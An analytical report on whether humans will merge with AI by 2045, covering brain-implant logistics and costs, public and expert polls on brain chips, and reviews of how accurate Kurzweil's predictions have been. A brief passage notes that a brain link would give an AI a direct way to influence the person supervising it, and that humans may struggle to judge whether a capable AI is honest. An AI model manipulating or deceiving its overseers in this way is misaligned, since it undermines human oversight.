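Implants also wear out or become obsolete. If each lasted ten years, keeping 940 million people supplied would take 94 million replacement operations a year, the same rate as the initial expansion. Many users would want to replace theirs sooner, because an implant from 2035 would look primitive by 2045. Users would also need checkups, as people with cochlear implants do for life, usually every six or 12 months after the first year.

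Cost is a smaller obstacle in the long run. Neuralink's revenue targets work out to $50,000 per operation. *Equitable access to cochlear implants* gives a similar price, $40,000 to $60,000, for a cochlear implant in the United States without insurance. At $50,000 each, 940 million implants would cost $47 trillion. At $10,500, Neuralink's 2023 estimate of its own cost per operation, they would cost about $10 trillion, or $1 trillion a year for ten years. At $2,000, they would cost about $190 billion a year over the same period. Phone buyers already spend more than that, so a useful brain link at that price could find enough customers, though many of the world's poorest people still couldn't afford it.

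### Could AI shorten the wait?

All of these estimates assume that people develop the technology at roughly today's pace. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that powerful AI could make progress much faster. He imagined millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works many times faster than people, and predicted that they could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

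The best case for a faster path is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into a decade. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every seven years. At that pace, it would grow about 140-fold in 50 years and 20,000-fold in 100. Starting from the 1,000 electrodes in Neuralink's implant, AI could take the technology to between 140,000 and 20 million neurons within a decade. That would still be a tiny part of the 16 billion neurons in the neocortex, but it might be enough for a merger if a person needs to share only a small sample of neurons with a computer. AI might also find a method that doesn't follow the old trend. Investment is also growing. Peel and colleagues report that BCI companies raised more than $1 billion in 2026, compared with $1.56 billion in the previous four years combined.

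Amodei recognized that experiments on living things take time however clever the experimenter is. He argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs work weakly, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit, and that they would detect the benefit of a much better treatment sooner. The benefits of a brain implant can be seen quickly, since Neuralink's first user could control a cursor almost immediately. But for healthy people the main question is how often the device causes harm. A larger benefit doesn't make rare harms easier to detect, so a trial would still need thousands of users.

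Larger trials can detect rarer harms, but following 30,000 people for one year doesn't directly show what happens in the tenth. AI could improve predictions of late harms by modeling how brain tissue reacts to an implant or by finding early warning signs, but researchers would still have to check those predictions against people who had lived with the device for years. Regulators could approve an implant earlier and monitor users afterward, as they sometimes do with treatments for seriously ill patients, but they have less reason to do so for healthy people, who lose little by waiting.

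A favorable schedule is still possible. Suppose superhuman AI arrives by 2030 and, by 2035, designs a safe link that needs no surgery. If human trials and approval took three years, companies would have seven years left before 2045 and would have to reach about 134 million people a year. Phone makers sell more than a billion smartphones a year, so production wouldn't be the problem. But every step would have to go well, and each is more doubtful than the arrival of powerful AI. Amodei thought that mind uploading would probably take longer than his five to ten years, even with powerful AI.

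Forecasters disagree about how quickly progress in AI would change the physical world. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely several extreme events were, such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year. The specialists' median estimates were all above 18 percent, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent. The disagreement remained when both groups assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and human intervention. The groups were very small and none of the questions concerned brain implants, but the case for a rapid merger also depends on how quickly AI would change the physical world.

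Health forecasts are a closer comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth LEAP survey, from June and July 2026. The panel gave separate forecasts for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. The table shows the experts' median forecasts.

| Outcome | Recent figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
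|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| Yearly growth of advanced economies in 2050 | About 2% | | 5% |

An extra decade of life for the average American would be a huge gain, and 5 percent growth would be more than double the recent rate. But these effects are much smaller than you would expect from a century of medical progress in ten years. Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expects half a million people to die in 2050 from three diseases that doctors can already prevent or treat. Many forecasters blamed poverty and weak health systems, which a better drug doesn't fix. The same problems would slow the spread of a brain implant, which is harder to deliver than a pill.

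Experts have underestimated AI before, especially in mathematics, and they may be underestimating it here. The median expert did give a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent in advanced economies. But AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence about medicine than about science that can be done entirely on a computer, because proofs don't need the factories, clinics and ten-year follow-ups that medicine can require.

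### The argument that people must keep up

Musk and Altman give a reason for expecting people to accept these risks. In 2017 Musk argued that people would have to connect their brains to technology to avoid becoming "effectively useless, or like a pet". Altman's version, from the same year, is more concerned with conflict between people and AI. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will surpass people at most intellectual work.
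2. People who remain as they are will then lose their economic value, their influence over the future, or both.
3. The main thing separating people from AI's abilities is the slow connection between brain and computer.
4. With a fast enough connection, a person and an AI together could compete with an AI alone.
5. People therefore have to merge with AI, and will choose to do so.

The prediction that AI will surpass people is now quite plausible. Whether people would then lose out is less certain, because it depends on who owns the AI systems, what laws govern them and whether their developers can make them act in people's interests. Retired people and children are not anyone's pets, although they live on wealth that others produce. But they depend on institutions that people control, and Musk and Altman are right to worry about what happens if people lose that control.

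The claims about the connection are the weakest part. Musk says people communicate so slowly that they are as uninformative to a computer as a plant is to a person, and that Neuralink could speed up their output by a factor of 1,000 to 1 million or more. If deliberate thought runs at about 10 bits per second, as Zheng and Meister's estimate suggests, almost all of that extra capacity would go unused.

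Critics therefore object that a fast machine gains nothing from a slow brain attached to it. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, makes the objection precise. Let b be the share of a task that the brain has to do, and let the machine do the rest s times as fast as a person could. The pair then works faster than the person alone by a factor of

1 / (b + (1 − b)/s).

If the machine is 1,000 times as fast as the brain and the brain does 10 percent of the task, the two together are about 10 times as fast as the person alone. If the brain does 1 percent, they are about 91 times as fast. An AI that does the whole task by itself is 1,000 times as fast. Making the machine faster barely helps the pair, because the brain's share takes up almost all the time.

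In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to teams of people and computers, because they knew when to trust which program. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely adds anything. A slow partner is valuable as long as it can do something the fast one can't, but the argument for merging assumes that AI will surpass people at nearly everything.

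Kurzweil could answer that the brain wouldn't stay slow, because the nonbiological part of a mind would grow until it did almost all the thinking, which would make b very small in the formula. The pair could then keep up, but only because the machine was doing the work, and the machine could do it as well without the person.

A better reply is that people would contribute goals instead of speed. Someone has to decide what the AI should work on, and a company's owner can direct it without thinking faster than the employees. But directing an AI requires sending it little information, so a person can do it by voice or on a phone. The hard part is understanding what a much more capable system is doing and judging whether it is being honest. A brain link might help if it let people absorb complicated ideas faster, but nobody has shown that it could. It would also give the AI a direct way to influence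 the person supervising it.

Timing is another difficulty, because if superhuman AI has to invent the brain link, people will already have fallen behind by the time they can use it. The link might arrive too late to help unless people had found some other way to keep AI safe and share its benefits in the meantime, in which case they would no longer have to merge to keep up.

Competition among people is a more convincing reason for mass adoption. An implant could give an office worker an advantage over colleagues without implants, even if it didn't let the worker match an AI. Forlini describes how a BCI might let employees type and navigate their computers faster, and also record whether they were concentrating. If employers began to prefer workers with implants, others might get them for fear of losing their jobs, much as people now get phones because they need them for work.

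Widespread adoption would require an implant that gives healthy people a clear advantage over ordinary AI use, which keeps improving. The LEAP panel estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. People get that value without surgery, so an implant's added benefits would have to justify its risks.

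## Polls of the public and of executives cited as evidence

Kurzweil's forecast requires a large share of people to accept a brain link, and some polls seem to show that many people would, or that they expect such devices soon. Polls can measure both willingness and expectation, but neither is a forecast of what will happen. Someone may expect implants to become common and still refuse one, or want an implant that no company ever manages to build.

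### What Americans expect and what they want

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (2016) covers both what people expect from these technologies and whether they would use them. Pew surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,726 US adults in March 2016, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Pew Research Center's *Survey questionnaire and topline* (2016) includes a question on whether "computer chips will be routinely embedded in our bodies" before 2066. Of the respondents, 11 percent said this will definitely happen and 43 percent said it probably will, a total of 54 percent. This is weak support for a merger by 2045, because the deadline is 21 years later than Kurzweil's and the question covers any chip anywhere in the body, including a glucose sensor or an identity tag under the skin.

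The survey also described a chip that doctors would implant in the brains of healthy people, giving them "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". About 32 percent said they would want one, including 10 percent who definitely would, and 66 percent said they would not. Support fell as the enhancement grew. If the implant let people always perform at their own previous best, 47 percent considered it an appropriate use of technology. If it raised them far above any known human, which is what Kurzweil predicts, 30 percent considered it appropriate and 67 percent said it would take technology too far.

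These attitudes may change. About 61 percent of respondents had heard nothing about such implants. Of that group, 28 percent wanted one, compared with about 40 percent of those who had heard at least a little. Pew Research Center's *Americans wary of using chip implants to boost brain power* (2016) cautions that this gap may exist because technology enthusiasts are more likely to have heard of the idea. It also notes that many people once considered cars and smartphones unnecessary luxuries.

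A second survey, of 10,260 US adults in November 2021, found less interest. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in 2022, reports that 20 percent would want a brain chip to process information better and 78 percent would not. Thirteen percent thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56 percent thought it would be bad. The drop from 32 to 20 percent is too large to be chance, but the two surveys described the chip differently, so the drop doesn't prove that people had turned against implants.

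Opinion depended heavily on what the chip was for.

| Use of a brain chip | Favor | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Helping paralyzed people move | 77% | 8% |
| Turning thoughts into text | 32% | 34% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% |

Searching the internet by thought was the least popular of these uses, and it is the closest to the connection Kurzweil predicts between the neocortex and the cloud. The strong support for helping paralyzed people is good news for Neuralink's current trials, but it is not evidence of demand among healthy people.

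Twenty percent of Americans said yes to an implant, twice the 10 percent that mass adoption would require. If everyone who said yes got one, and the rest of the world felt as Americans do, enough people would be willing for Kurzweil's forecast to come true. But respondents could say yes without paying, taking time off work or signing a consent form listing the risk of bleeding in the brain. Most people who could benefit from a cochlear implant don't have one, although it restores hearing.

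Social pressure might eventually lead more than 20 percent to accept a brain chip. Six in ten respondents thought that most people would feel pressure to get one if the chips became widespread. This fits the argument that workers would adopt implants to keep up with their colleagues. But that pressure would begin only after many people already had implants, so it can't explain why the first tens of millions would get them.

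### How a different question changes the answer

The 2021 survey also found that 59 percent of respondents would consider the widespread use of brain chips "more acceptable" if people could turn them on and off. Fortune covered this finding under a much more encouraging headline, *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, and Vanian (2022) wrote that six in ten Americans would consider a brain chip under that condition. But a person who strongly opposes brain chips can find one with an off switch slightly more acceptable and still never consider having it.

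Polls by other organizations show how much the result depends on the question.

- YouGov's *Computer chip technology* reports a survey from February 2024 in 17 countries and territories. On average, 20 percent would consider a chip in their brain. The share who would not was 79 percent in Britain, 76 percent in the United States and 65 percent in Hong Kong and Singapore.
- The polling company Opinium questioned 14,500 people in 16 countries for the cybersecurity firm Kaspersky in July 2020. The Standard's *The future is cyborg* reports that 63 percent would consider augmenting their bodies with technology, mostly to improve their health.
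- Tidio, which sells marketing and communication software, found in 2021 that 57 percent of its respondents were eager to transfer their consciousness to a machine or another body and live forever. BetaNews' *Who wants to be a cyborg* (2021) reports that more than 75 percent were willing to have a microchip for health monitoring.

YouGov's American result is very close to the 78 percent who rejected a brain chip in 2021, which makes both more credible. The higher figures for acceptance come from questions about something other than a brain implant. Augmenting the body can include devices far from the brain, and Tidio's question about consciousness offered eternal life. Many people who wouldn't have surgery to concentrate better might accept a lot of risk to avoid dying.

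Support also varied widely between the countries in Kaspersky's survey. Only 25 percent of people in Britain, 32 percent in France and 36 percent in Switzerland supported augmentation, so the overall average of 63 percent depends on which countries Opinium included. It can't be taken as the view of people worldwide, or even in Europe.

### The implantable phone

Executives and technical experts may know more than the public about what companies will be able to sell. *Deep Shift* (2015) reports a survey of people in information and communications technology by the World Economic Forum, the organization that holds the annual meeting in Davos. A Forum council launched the survey in March 2015 and received 816 responses. Respondents estimated when each of 21 technologies would reach a "tipping point", which for implants was "the first implantable mobile phone available commercially".

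About 82 percent expected that phone within ten years. The average expected year was 2023, but that leaves out the 8.9 percent who answered "never", which makes the average earlier than it should be. The omission doesn't affect the 82 percent figure or explain why the prediction failed.

No company was selling an implantable mobile phone by the end of 2025. The prediction required only one commercial product, anywhere and at any price, so it clearly failed. The closest devices, implanted brain-computer interfaces, were still in medical trials. In June 2026, *Superintelligence Superintimate* classed such systems with pacemakers and cochlear implants, "not consumer wearables".

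The respondents were also wrong about driverless cars. About 78 percent expected these to make up a tenth of all cars on US roads by 2025, but the actual share was far lower. Both predictions depended on more than software. An implant has to be safe inside a body for years, and a tenth of American cars is tens of millions of vehicles. People who work in software may be used to products that spread much faster.

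The survey also gives a reason not to treat AI and implants as one trend. Seventy-five percent of respondents expected AI to perform 30 percent of corporate audits by 2025, and a larger share expected an implantable phone by then. AI has since become an ordinary office tool, while phones are still not implanted.

Even if the prediction had come true, it would have been little evidence of merger, because a phone implanted in someone's arm could have met the definition without any connection to the brain. The report speculated that such devices might communicate unspoken thoughts, but it did not ask respondents when that would happen. CBS News' *The mobile phone of the future will be implanted in your head* blurred the difference between opinion and fact by presenting a phone in the head as the future "according to a new survey", although the tipping point did not mention the head.

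### Thought control by 2030

Ericsson, the Swedish maker of mobile network equipment, surveyed consumers about a technology much closer to a brain link. Its *10 Hot Consumer Trends 2030* is based on an October 2019 online survey of 7,608 people aged 15 to 69 in 15 large cities. About six in ten expected that by 2030 they could think "show map" and see a map through augmented-reality glasses, which overlay images on the wearer's view. About half expected to answer short messages by thought alone, and 40 percent expected to share thoughts directly with friends and family.

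Ericsson surveyed only people who regularly used augmented reality, virtual reality or virtual assistants, or intended to, and did not mean the sample to represent the public. It estimates that they represent 46 million of the 248 million people in those metropolitan areas. It argues that early adopters are especially useful for exploring expectations about technology. They may be good judges of which products they would like to try, but using a virtual-reality headset doesn't give them the expertise to decode thoughts through the skull.

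Ericsson's earlier surveys suggest that its respondents tend to be too optimistic. In its 2015 trend report, more than two-thirds believed communicating by thought would be commonplace by 2020. That did not happen, and the 2019 survey found substantial support for a similar idea, this time for 2030. In a 2017 report, four in five users of augmented and virtual reality expected these technologies to be as common as the internet within three years. Ericsson concedes they have not reached the mainstream as quickly as early adopters predicted.

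Some of the 2030 expectations could still come partly true. A headset that detects a few simple commands would loosely meet the "show map" expectation, and an AI system could turn a very small signal into a complete message. Sharing thoughts directly is much harder, because it requires reading information from one person's brain and writing it into another's. Nothing in the medical trials suggests that ordinary consumers will be doing this by 2030, which is four years away.

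Ericsson also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its report ties the "internet of senses" to fast 5G networks, which it sells, and includes the company's vision of digitally communicated thoughts by 2030. Ericsson chose which futures people could react to, though this doesn't make the survey results false.

### Gartner's 30 percent

In 2024, Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicted that 30 percent of knowledge workers would be "enhanced by, and dependent on" technologies such as two-way brain-machine interfaces by 2030, up from less than 1 percent in 2024. Workers would need these technologies to stay relevant as AI spread through the workplace. Fierce Network's *Gartner predicts mind-reading marketers (and other tech trends that are less appalling)* quotes the prediction in full.

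Unlike the polls, this is a forecast, and it comes with no sample, model or data series to support it. Growth from 1 percent to 30 percent in six years would mean doubling about every 15 months. But "less than 1 percent" could be almost zero. If the starting share was one worker in 100,000, it would have to double about every five months. Without knowing the starting share, readers can't judge whether the forecast continues an existing trend.

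The phrase "technologies such as" also leaves the category very broad. At the conference where Gartner presented the forecast, its analyst Gene Alvarez described earbuds that detect when a truck driver is drowsy, and a vest, hat or pair of glasses that might give a worker new skills. If employers distribute millions of drowsiness detectors by 2030, someone might count the forecast as a success. But a driver who takes out the earbuds after a shift has not merged with a machine, and calling that driver dependent on them would be a stretch.

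If the forecast is about implants, it has almost no chance of coming true, because companies are still testing the leading devices on small groups of patients. In its *Market Guide for Bidirectional Brain-Machine Interfaces* (August 2024), Gartner acknowledges that some products are at an early stage but argues that others already have value in diagnosis, training and worker safety.

Gartner's promotional page *Neurological Enhancement Will Alter Your Business* is less definite than the forecast, saying only that knowledge workers "may be" enhanced by and dependent on these technologies. Unlike the 30 percent figure, which anyone can check in 2030, that claim cannot be disproved. People who repeat the 30 percent figure should at least state which devices they are counting.

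### Elon University's experts

The title of *Being Human in 2035* suggests that it might be about human-machine merger. The report presents a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, which has no connection with Elon Musk. The center sent its questions to more than 2,000 people it considered experts, including technologists, academics, policy specialists and writers. Between late December 2024 and the start of February 2025, 301 people answered at least part of the questionnaire, and 191 of those answered an open essay question.

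The center calls the exercise a "nonscientific" canvass. It chose whom to invite and encouraged them to share the link, so the percentages describe only the people who replied, not experts in general. About 61 percent of respondents expected AI to bring "deep and meaningful" or "fundamental, revolutionary" change to people's capacities and behavior by 2035.

Respondents to the survey behind the 61 percent figure considered how using AI might affect traits such as empathy, curiosity and confidence, all of which a chatbot could change. The questions mention a "Humanity-Plus-AI future" and people's "operating system", but none is about brain implants or a direct link to a computer, so the figure doesn't show support for a merger. Half of the respondents expected more harm than good to people's ability and willingness to think deeply, while 40 percent expected more good than harm to decision-making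 and problem-solving.

The essays are more useful for their arguments than for counting opinions. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* quotes David Vivancos, who expects people to have to choose between remaining "classic humans" and using technology to enhance or replace some of their abilities. An earlier contributor told the Imagining the Digital Future Center in November 2023 that AI might lead people toward "becoming cyborgs as we merge with machines". That was one of more than 150 answers, so attributing it to "a survey of experts" would present one person's suggestion as a collective finding.

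The Imagining the Digital Future Center's 2026 canvass, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, was further from the subject of this report than its earlier work. The great majority of respondents wanted institutions to help people cope with the effects of AI.

### What transhumanist readers believed

Polls of transhumanists seem to point the other way, because even people sympathetic to the idea appeared to doubt it. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, polled its website's readers in 2009. Treder (2009), in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, reported that only 6 percent agreed that a technological singularity was "certain to occur before the middle of this century". Fewer than one in ten seemed to agree that uploading human personalities to computers was "bound to happen".

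Treder then corrected the article after a reader noticed a mistake. The polling software showed each statement's share of all the choices readers made, not the percentage of readers who agreed with it. If 100 readers each choose five statements and 30 of them choose the one about the Singularity, that statement gets 30 of the 500 choices, or 6 percent, although 30 percent of readers agree with it. The poll can rank the statements by popularity, but it can't show that few readers believed in uploading.

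The wording would have been a problem even with better software. The poll deliberately used words such as "certain" and "bound to happen". A reader who thought uploading had a 90 percent chance of success could reasonably have rejected the statement, so low agreement might have reflected reluctance to call success certain rather than doubt about the technology.

IEET's *Tech Pace Fast, Opposition Uncertain* (2010) reports a poll that asked readers to choose among four scenarios for the next 15 to 20 years, which combined fast or slow technological development with strong or weak opposition to transhumanism. An overwhelming majority expected development to remain fast, but readers disagreed about the opposition. The poll isn't evidence of public views on uploading, because it did not ask about uploading and its respondents were volunteers from the website of an institute devoted to transhumanism.

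### A stated share of humanity

The claim that a particular share of humanity will merge with machines by mid-century does not appear to come from any survey. The closest evidence is from public polls on who would want an implant, but the finding that 20 percent of Americans wanted a brain chip in 2021 is not a prediction that 20 percent of people will have one in 2050. Such a forecast would require assumptions about when the device will exist, what it will do, how safe it will be and what it will cost, none of which the respondents supplied.

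CBN News' *Would you microchip your brain* reports that the pollster Zogby asked people about a prediction, attributed to the World Economic Forum's founder Klaus Schwab, that humans will one day "merge" with AI. Respondents could say that this would improve their lives or that they were not interested. The same poll made people choose whether Musk's brain implants would improve lives or bring humanity under "totalitarian control", and 77 percent chose the latter. Someone who expected implants to be useful for paralyzed patients and unremarkable for everyone else had no suitable answer. The question about merging gave no date and did not ask whether it would happen, so even a unanimous response would not show what share of people will have merged with AI in 2045.

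## How Kurzweil's own predictions have fared

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and concluded that 86 percent had come true. People who later scored the same chapter independently counted fewer than half as correct. Kurzweil's supporters often cite the 86 percent figure. If that figure is right, his record is a reason to trust the 2045 forecast despite the gaps in its reasoning.

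### How he reached 86 percent

Kurzweil marked 115 predictions as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. He called a prediction essentially correct if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he thought it likely to within a year or two. The 86 percent includes both the correct and the essentially correct predictions, 127 out of 147.

He defends this category with the example of his Turing test bet against Mitch Kapor. If a computer passed the test in 2033 instead of 2029, Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil argues that his view of the future would still have been the right one, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is a fair point about a forecast made 30 years ahead, but a two-year error matters more in a ten-year forecast. The same 20% error in his 2005 forecast would move the Singularity from 2045 to 2053.

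However, late predictions explain little of the disagreement between Kurzweil and outside scorers. Without the 12 predictions he marked "essentially correct", his score would still be 78 percent, and the main outside assessment of his 2009 predictions also allowed two extra years. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about predictions he marked simply as correct. For example, he marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and in jewelry such as rings and earrings. His evidence included music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.

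### Lenient and strict readings

The table shows that the same prediction can get very different marks. The strict readings compare the ordinary meaning of the words with the situation in 2009.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's mark | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| People typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | Essentially correct, because a phone, camera, headset, desktop computer and printer contain close to a dozen processors | False, because several processors in one device are not several computers |
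| People create most text by speech recognition | Partially correct, because dictation apps had just become popular | False, because most people still typed |
| Cables are disappearing, and components such as displays and printers communicate wirelessly | Correct, because he never said that cables would already be gone | Partly true, because most displays still had cables |

A lenient reader could find some truth in all three predictions, but a strict reader would accept only part of one. The speech prediction is the easiest to judge, because Kurzweil concedes that most text was not dictated. The prediction about cables is harder to judge.

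A very lenient reading can also count a prediction as correct because of something that had already happened when it was made. In 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that if smartphones and other small devices count as a disappearance, computers had already disappeared when he spoke.

The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but local roads would remain mostly conventional. The scorer counted these as two claims, the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two even though the passage's main idea had failed.

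### Scores from volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, organized the best-known outside assessments. For the first, *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Seven years later he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 of 46 volunteers returned ratings.

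| | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 172 | 105 |
| Raters | 9 | 34 |
| Individual ratings | 531 | 3,078 |
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Armstrong told the first group to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction. He told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements, but also not to penalize obvious predictions. A statement counted as true if it came true by 2011.

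The 2009 statements received only about three ratings each on average, and one volunteer, who rated all 172, supplied nearly a third of the ratings. Giving each volunteer equal weight hardly changed the result. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, rating 30 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Its members chose which statements to rate, so their result is less reliable.

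*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* allowed no grace period, so a statement had to be true in that year. This probably explains some of the drop in his score, but the longer forecasting period must also have made the task harder.

The 2019 raters agreed moderately well. For a typical statement, the standard deviation of their scores was just under one point. It would have been 1.4 if they had spread their answers evenly over the scale and 2 if half had chosen "true" and half "false". They were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false. These predicted realistic virtual presence or simulated touch, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. The statement with the best average score was a fairly safe prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. The next best was a more impressive prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable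 encryption and still worry about privacy because databases recorded almost everything they did.

No one knows how well an informed person would have scored with a similar list in 1999. Armstrong considers even 30 percent much better than chance, since there are many more ways for a specific prediction to be false than true. But chance is a low standard, because anyone who followed technology in 1999 could have predicted lighter laptops. The assessments are good evidence that Kurzweil overestimates his accuracy, but weaker evidence about whether he predicts better than other experts.

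### Luu's 7 percent

In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and rated Kurzweil's predictions 7 percent accurate. Luu took the predictions from a Wikipedia list that an article had cited in support of the 86 percent claim, so he did not regrade the same 147 predictions, and his figure reflects one strict reader's judgment. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent, so Kurzweil did about as well as these other futurists. The programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote about his own industry, scored 50 percent.

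Luu also objects to the way people use Armstrong's percentages. In the 2019 assessment, 12 percent of the ratings were "true", which doesn't mean that 12 percent of the predictions came true. If one rater in eight called every prediction true and the others called them all false, about 12 percent of the ratings would be "true" even though most raters had rejected every prediction. Luu averaged the scores for each statement and found that only three of the 105 rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false".

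Luu is right about what the percentages mean, but his averaging biases scores toward the middle of the scale, leaving fewer statements at either end. Quoting Kurzweil's three true predictions as "3 percent accuracy" would be misleading without adding that 70 of the 105 were neither clearly true nor clearly false. Luu also calls the pooled ratings nonsensical because volunteers could skip statements. That problem was small for the 2019 predictions, since 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement and removing the four who left gaps made no noticeable difference.

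None of these methods gives a figure close to 86 percent. For the 2009 predictions, the most useful figure is 42 percent true or weakly true, because it comes from several people applying reasonable rules. The corresponding figure for the 2019 predictions is 24 percent.

### Software and bodies

An overall score is a limited guide to the merger forecast, because the merger depends on implants, nanotechnology and medicine as well as AI. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but predicted software much better.

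Several of his software predictions were good. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, which many researchers in 1999 would have doubted. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps became practical roughly in time for his 2019 predictions, though some came too late for his 2009 ones. He was wrong that dictation would replace the keyboard.

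The next table scores those of his predictions about bodies, brains, nanotechnology and immersive technology that have come due. Few of his predictions about brain links are due yet, so the table includes some predictions that are only indirectly relevant to merger.

| Prediction | Made in | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays in glasses and electronics in clothing provide full visual immersion, and computers disappear as separate objects | 2005 | 2010 | False |
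| Medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year | 2001 | 2011 | False |
| Life expectancy is over 100 | 1999 | 2019 | False; it was 78.9 in the United States |
| Computers are largely invisible and embedded everywhere, including in bodies | 1999 | 2019 | Partly true; medical implants contain computers, but few people have one |
| Convincing simulated touch for the whole body is widely available | 1999 | 2019 | False |
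| Circuits made of carbon nanotubes are common | 1999 | 2019 | False; chips are still silicon |
| Researchers begin to understand the brain's algorithms and use them to design neural networks | 1999 | 2019 | Partly true; most progress in AI did not depend on this |

*Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) covers the predictions about life expectancy and embedded computers. It also shows that Kurzweil got some predictions about computers wrong, not only ones about the body. He predicted that by 2019 a device costing about $4,000 in 1999 money would perform 20 million billion calculations per second. A fully equipped iMac Pro cost more than $10,000 that year and performed about 11 trillion, roughly 1,800 times fewer. Graphics cards offered more computing power for the money, but still fell short of the prediction. His predictions about software were the most accurate, since developers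 can copy and improve software without building anything new.

None of the seven predictions in the table was fully true. They are a small, selected group, so we can't tell from the count alone how much worse Kurzweil is on these subjects. One reader of Armstrong's 2019 results ran a statistical search for clusters in the ratings and found no dominant pattern, though the virtual reality predictions may have formed a group.

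The sizes of the errors are more convincing. Kurzweil's software predictions were often late by a few years or perhaps a decade. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy each year, but Luu found that the gain in the United States was only about 0.2 years. At that rate, life expectancy would take about 105 years to rise from 78.9 to 100. For a forecast dated 2045, it matters whether the delay is a decade or a century.

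Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999, but he has moved his date for the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life every year. In 2001 he predicted this for 2011, 10 years away. By 2016 he was predicting it for 2029, 13 years away.

No single correction to Kurzweil's dates fits his record, because AI seems to be close to his schedule while life expectancy is nowhere near it. Some of his defenders suggest that he is right about what will happen but too early about when. If he were always ten years early, the merger would come in 2055. If everything took twice as long as he expected, counting from 2005, it would come in 2085.

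### The 2029 prediction

Kurzweil deserves considerable credit for his 2029 date for human-level AI. It was far earlier than most people expected in 1999, and it remained so for many years. In 2016, AI researchers still didn't expect machines to be able to do every task until 2061. Kurzweil stood by his date publicly and bet on it in 2002.

In late 2026, many forecasters think Kurzweil's 2029 date for AGI is about right or even late, although experts who use a stricter definition of AGI, such as LEAP's, expect it much later. AI already seems good enough at conversation and many kinds of intellectual work to make his Turing test prediction very plausible. But if AGI means a computer that can do anything a human can, as he said on Science Friday, it would presumably include physical work, and 2029 could still prove too early.

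Kurzweil may have got the date almost exactly right, which was the hard part, but he was less accurate about how AI would get there. Progress depended more on better algorithms, and less on cheap hardware and brain research, than he expected. A strict scorer might deduct points for this, but Luu says he gave futurists credit for predictions that came true for the wrong reasons, and Kurzweil should get the same treatment.

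Kurzweil uses the law of accelerating returns to predict both AI and brain links, so it matters why AI arrived on time. If it did so partly because software made up for slow hardware, its arrival supports the law less than it first appears to. Brain surgery may have nothing equivalent to make up for slow progress.

### How far success with AI carries over

A successful AI prediction should raise confidence in Kurzweil's other predictions, but his failures on medicine and nanotechnology should lower it. A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts with three possibilities:

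- Kurzweil's method works for technology in general (30 percent).
- It works only for software (30 percent).
- It doesn't work, and any success is luck (40 percent).

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Kurzweil's method works in general and a 30 percent chance that it works only for software. In either case, his AI prediction has an 80 percent chance of success. If the method doesn't work for software, the prediction has a 10 percent chance. Once the prediction succeeds, both 30 percent probabilities rise to 46 percent, because success was equally likely in either case.

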